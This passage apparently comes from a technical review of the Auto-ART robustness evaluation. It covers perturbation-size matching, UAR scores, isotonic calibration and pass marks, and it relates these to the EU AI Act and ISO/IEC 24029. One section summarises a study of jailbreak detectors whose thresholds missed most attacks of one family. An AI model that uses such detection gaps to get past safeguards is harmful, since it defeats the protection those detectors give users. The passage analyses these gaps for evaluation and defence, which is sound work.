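2. Find the smallest size that either pushes a trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people.
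3. Start at the lower size and keep doubling it until reaching the upper one, measuring the ATA each time.
4. Choose the six sizes whose ATAs are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack, by the sum of the absolute differences.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, uses three sizes instead of six. The ℓ∞ attack has ATAs of 80, 60 and 40%. Fog has ATAs of 85, 79, 61, 42 and 20% at five sizes. The closest match to the ℓ∞ attack's ATAs is 79, 61 and 42%, with a total difference of 4 points, so the tester uses those three sizes of fog.

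The final score for a model $M$ under attack $A$ compares its accuracy with that of the reference networks:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A model with 60, 45 and 30% accuracy at the three fog sizes would score 100 × 135/182, or about 74. Dividing one sum by another keeps the score stable when accuracy is very low at some sizes. If the reference has 2% accuracy at a very large size and the model has 1%, the score at that size alone would be 50, but those accuracies barely change the sums.

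This method is more careful than the one Kang and colleagues used in their earlier paper on transfer between perturbation types. They matched the ends of each range there but warned that the sizes in between might still differ in strength, so they drew only conclusions that didn't depend on those intermediate sizes.

Matching can change which model looks best. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 (on the 0–255 scale), the ℓ∞ score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score over six other types of attack fell from 42.3 to 37.5. With a pass mark of 80 on the ℓ∞ score, the network that did better against the other attacks would fail.

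Even this procedure needed an adjustment between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the upper perturbation size is the one that pushes accuracy below 40% instead of 25%, because there are fewer classes. The 40% matches Talluri's pass mark only by coincidence. The usual correction for chance would turn 25% with 100 classes into about 32% with ten, so the choice of 40% must be partly a judgment.

The same idea could translate a pass mark from CIFAR-10 to another dataset. Suppose the pass mark on CIFAR-10 is 40% and a reference network reaches 50%, so the mark is 80% of the network's score. If the same kind of network reaches 30% on a new dataset, the mark there would be 24%. This suits a mark meant to show that a model was trained competently, because it compares the model with what a known method can achieve on the same images at the same perturbation budget.

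However, the reference network has to be well trained. XCiT-S12 reached 28.70% on ImageNet with one training recipe and 41.78% with another. A threshold set at 80% of the reference score would therefore be either 23.0% or 33.4%, a bigger difference than between the first three methods in the table above.

### Fitting a scale for each architecture

Talluri proposes correcting attack-free scores separately for each architecture family, using isotonic regression. This method finds the curve with the smallest squared error among those that never fall as the score rises. Where a higher score goes with a lower target value, the method replaces the target values involved with their average.

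Talluri's ten CIFAR-10 models show how a fitted curve can convert RDI into robust accuracy. Xu2023 has a lower RDI than the 28-layer Gowal2021 (0.59 against 0.61) but a higher robust accuracy (63.89% against 63.38%), and the curve gives both 63.6%. It also gives a single shared value to each of the other two pairs that RDI ranks in the wrong order, and it matches the remaining four models exactly. No fitted value differs from the model's actual robust accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points.

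The curve has only turned three wrong orders into ties, even though the result looks excellent. Within a family, the curve can never place a model with a lower RDI above one with a higher RDI. If a score ranked a family in exactly the reverse order, the best possible curve would be a flat line that gives every model the family's average.

Separate curves for each family can correct the order between families. For example, a curve for transformers could correct the nine-point underestimate for the vision transformer in Song and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet test, but with only one transformer, the curve would be a single point. Talluri plans to try 5, 10 and 20 calibration models.

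Architecture may also be the wrong way to group the models. By the earlier conversion, ordinary convolutional networks can have the same RDI as adversarially trained ones. If one network has 0% robust accuracy and another has 64% at the same RDI, the curve predicts the average, 32%, for both. The robust network then fails a 40% threshold, and splitting the models by architecture doesn't help because both are convolutional.

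The fit is also of little use near the pass mark. The least robust of the ten models has an RDI of 0.34 and 43.21% robust accuracy. If a tester extends the curve as a flat line below that point, it predicts 43.21% for every model with a lower RDI, so no model can fail.

Talluri proposes fitting AutoAttack ranks instead of accuracies. Ranks would be enough to choose which models to attack first, but ranking third in a calibration set doesn't show whether a model's accuracy is above or below 40%.

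### Two frozen thresholds in other fields

Two papers from 2026 froze a threshold and then measured its error rate under new conditions, a step missing from Auto-ART's validation. Neither paper is about image classifiers.

In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it would normally refuse. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users.

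The target false alarm rate was 5%, but a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in one collection, depending on the language model. On another collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the target.

A threshold based on 200 prompts is bound to be somewhat off, but chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. The size of the calibration set wasn't the main problem. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of real users' prompts, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold.

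Recalibrating on real prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector caught only 11.4% of one family of attacks on the language model Llama-2. It still ranked those attacks well, since a randomly chosen one had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold, and allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% would have caught all of them. Similarly, a robustness measure can have a high Kendall τ and still have a high error rate at a given threshold.

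MTK scores prompts by comparing them with known harmless and malicious examples, so the choice of examples also affected detection. Replacing a third of one group of malicious examples with imitations of the missed attacks raised detection of those attacks on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. On another model, Mistral, the same kind of change cut average detection of the other 11 attack families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A tester who fits a robustness score to known failures could face the same trade-off if most of those failures are of one kind.

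The other test went much better. In *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for invisible watermarks in images generated during a chat, using 37 fine-tuned versions of two image-generating models. For each version, they set a threshold that about 1% of 250 unmarked images exceeded, then kept it fixed while adding up to three unrelated exchanges to the chat before the image request.

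Over 147 held-out conditions, the median false-alarm rate was 0.40%, the mean 0.84% and the maximum 4.00%. The rate was above 1% in 44 conditions, or 30%. Each rate came from only 250 images, so if every true rate were exactly 1%, about 46% of the measured rates would be above 1% by chance.

The 4.00% maximum probably comes from the small calibration sets rather than the longer chats, because the same maximum occurred with no extra exchanges. Braun and colleagues also varied the number of calibration images. With 25 images, one calibration in ten gave a false-alarm rate of about 8% or more, and that figure fell to 1.8% with 250 images.

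The watermark test was easier because only the length of the chat changed and every version of the model had its own threshold. The jailbreak detectors were tested on prompts from a different population, which is closer to applying a CIFAR-10 warning limit to ImageNet. A single limit for all models, like Auto-ART's, must also work despite differences between models.

### What the law and standards require

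Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article doesn't specify a minimum robust accuracy, a perturbation budget, a norm or an attack.

The legal terms don't quite match those of machine learning. The article's paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity, where the article calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require the same for robust accuracy.

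A 40% pass mark on CIFAR-10 therefore neither proves nor disproves compliance. A provider who uses a threshold as evidence has to explain why it is appropriate for the system, and a record of the costs, budget, reference models and error rates would help.

More specific methods may follow, because the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting the Act's provisions on these subjects into practice, and aims to inform the benchmarks, measurement methods and future harmonised standards.

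The duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, they start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already regulated by EU safety law. The August 2026 date in Auto-ART is outdated.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Talluri says its third part covers statistical methods and dates the ballot on the draft to February 2026. Auto-ART links its certification tools to this part but cites no pass mark, warning limit or budget from it. Article 15 doesn't mention the series, so following it does not in itself meet the article's requirements.
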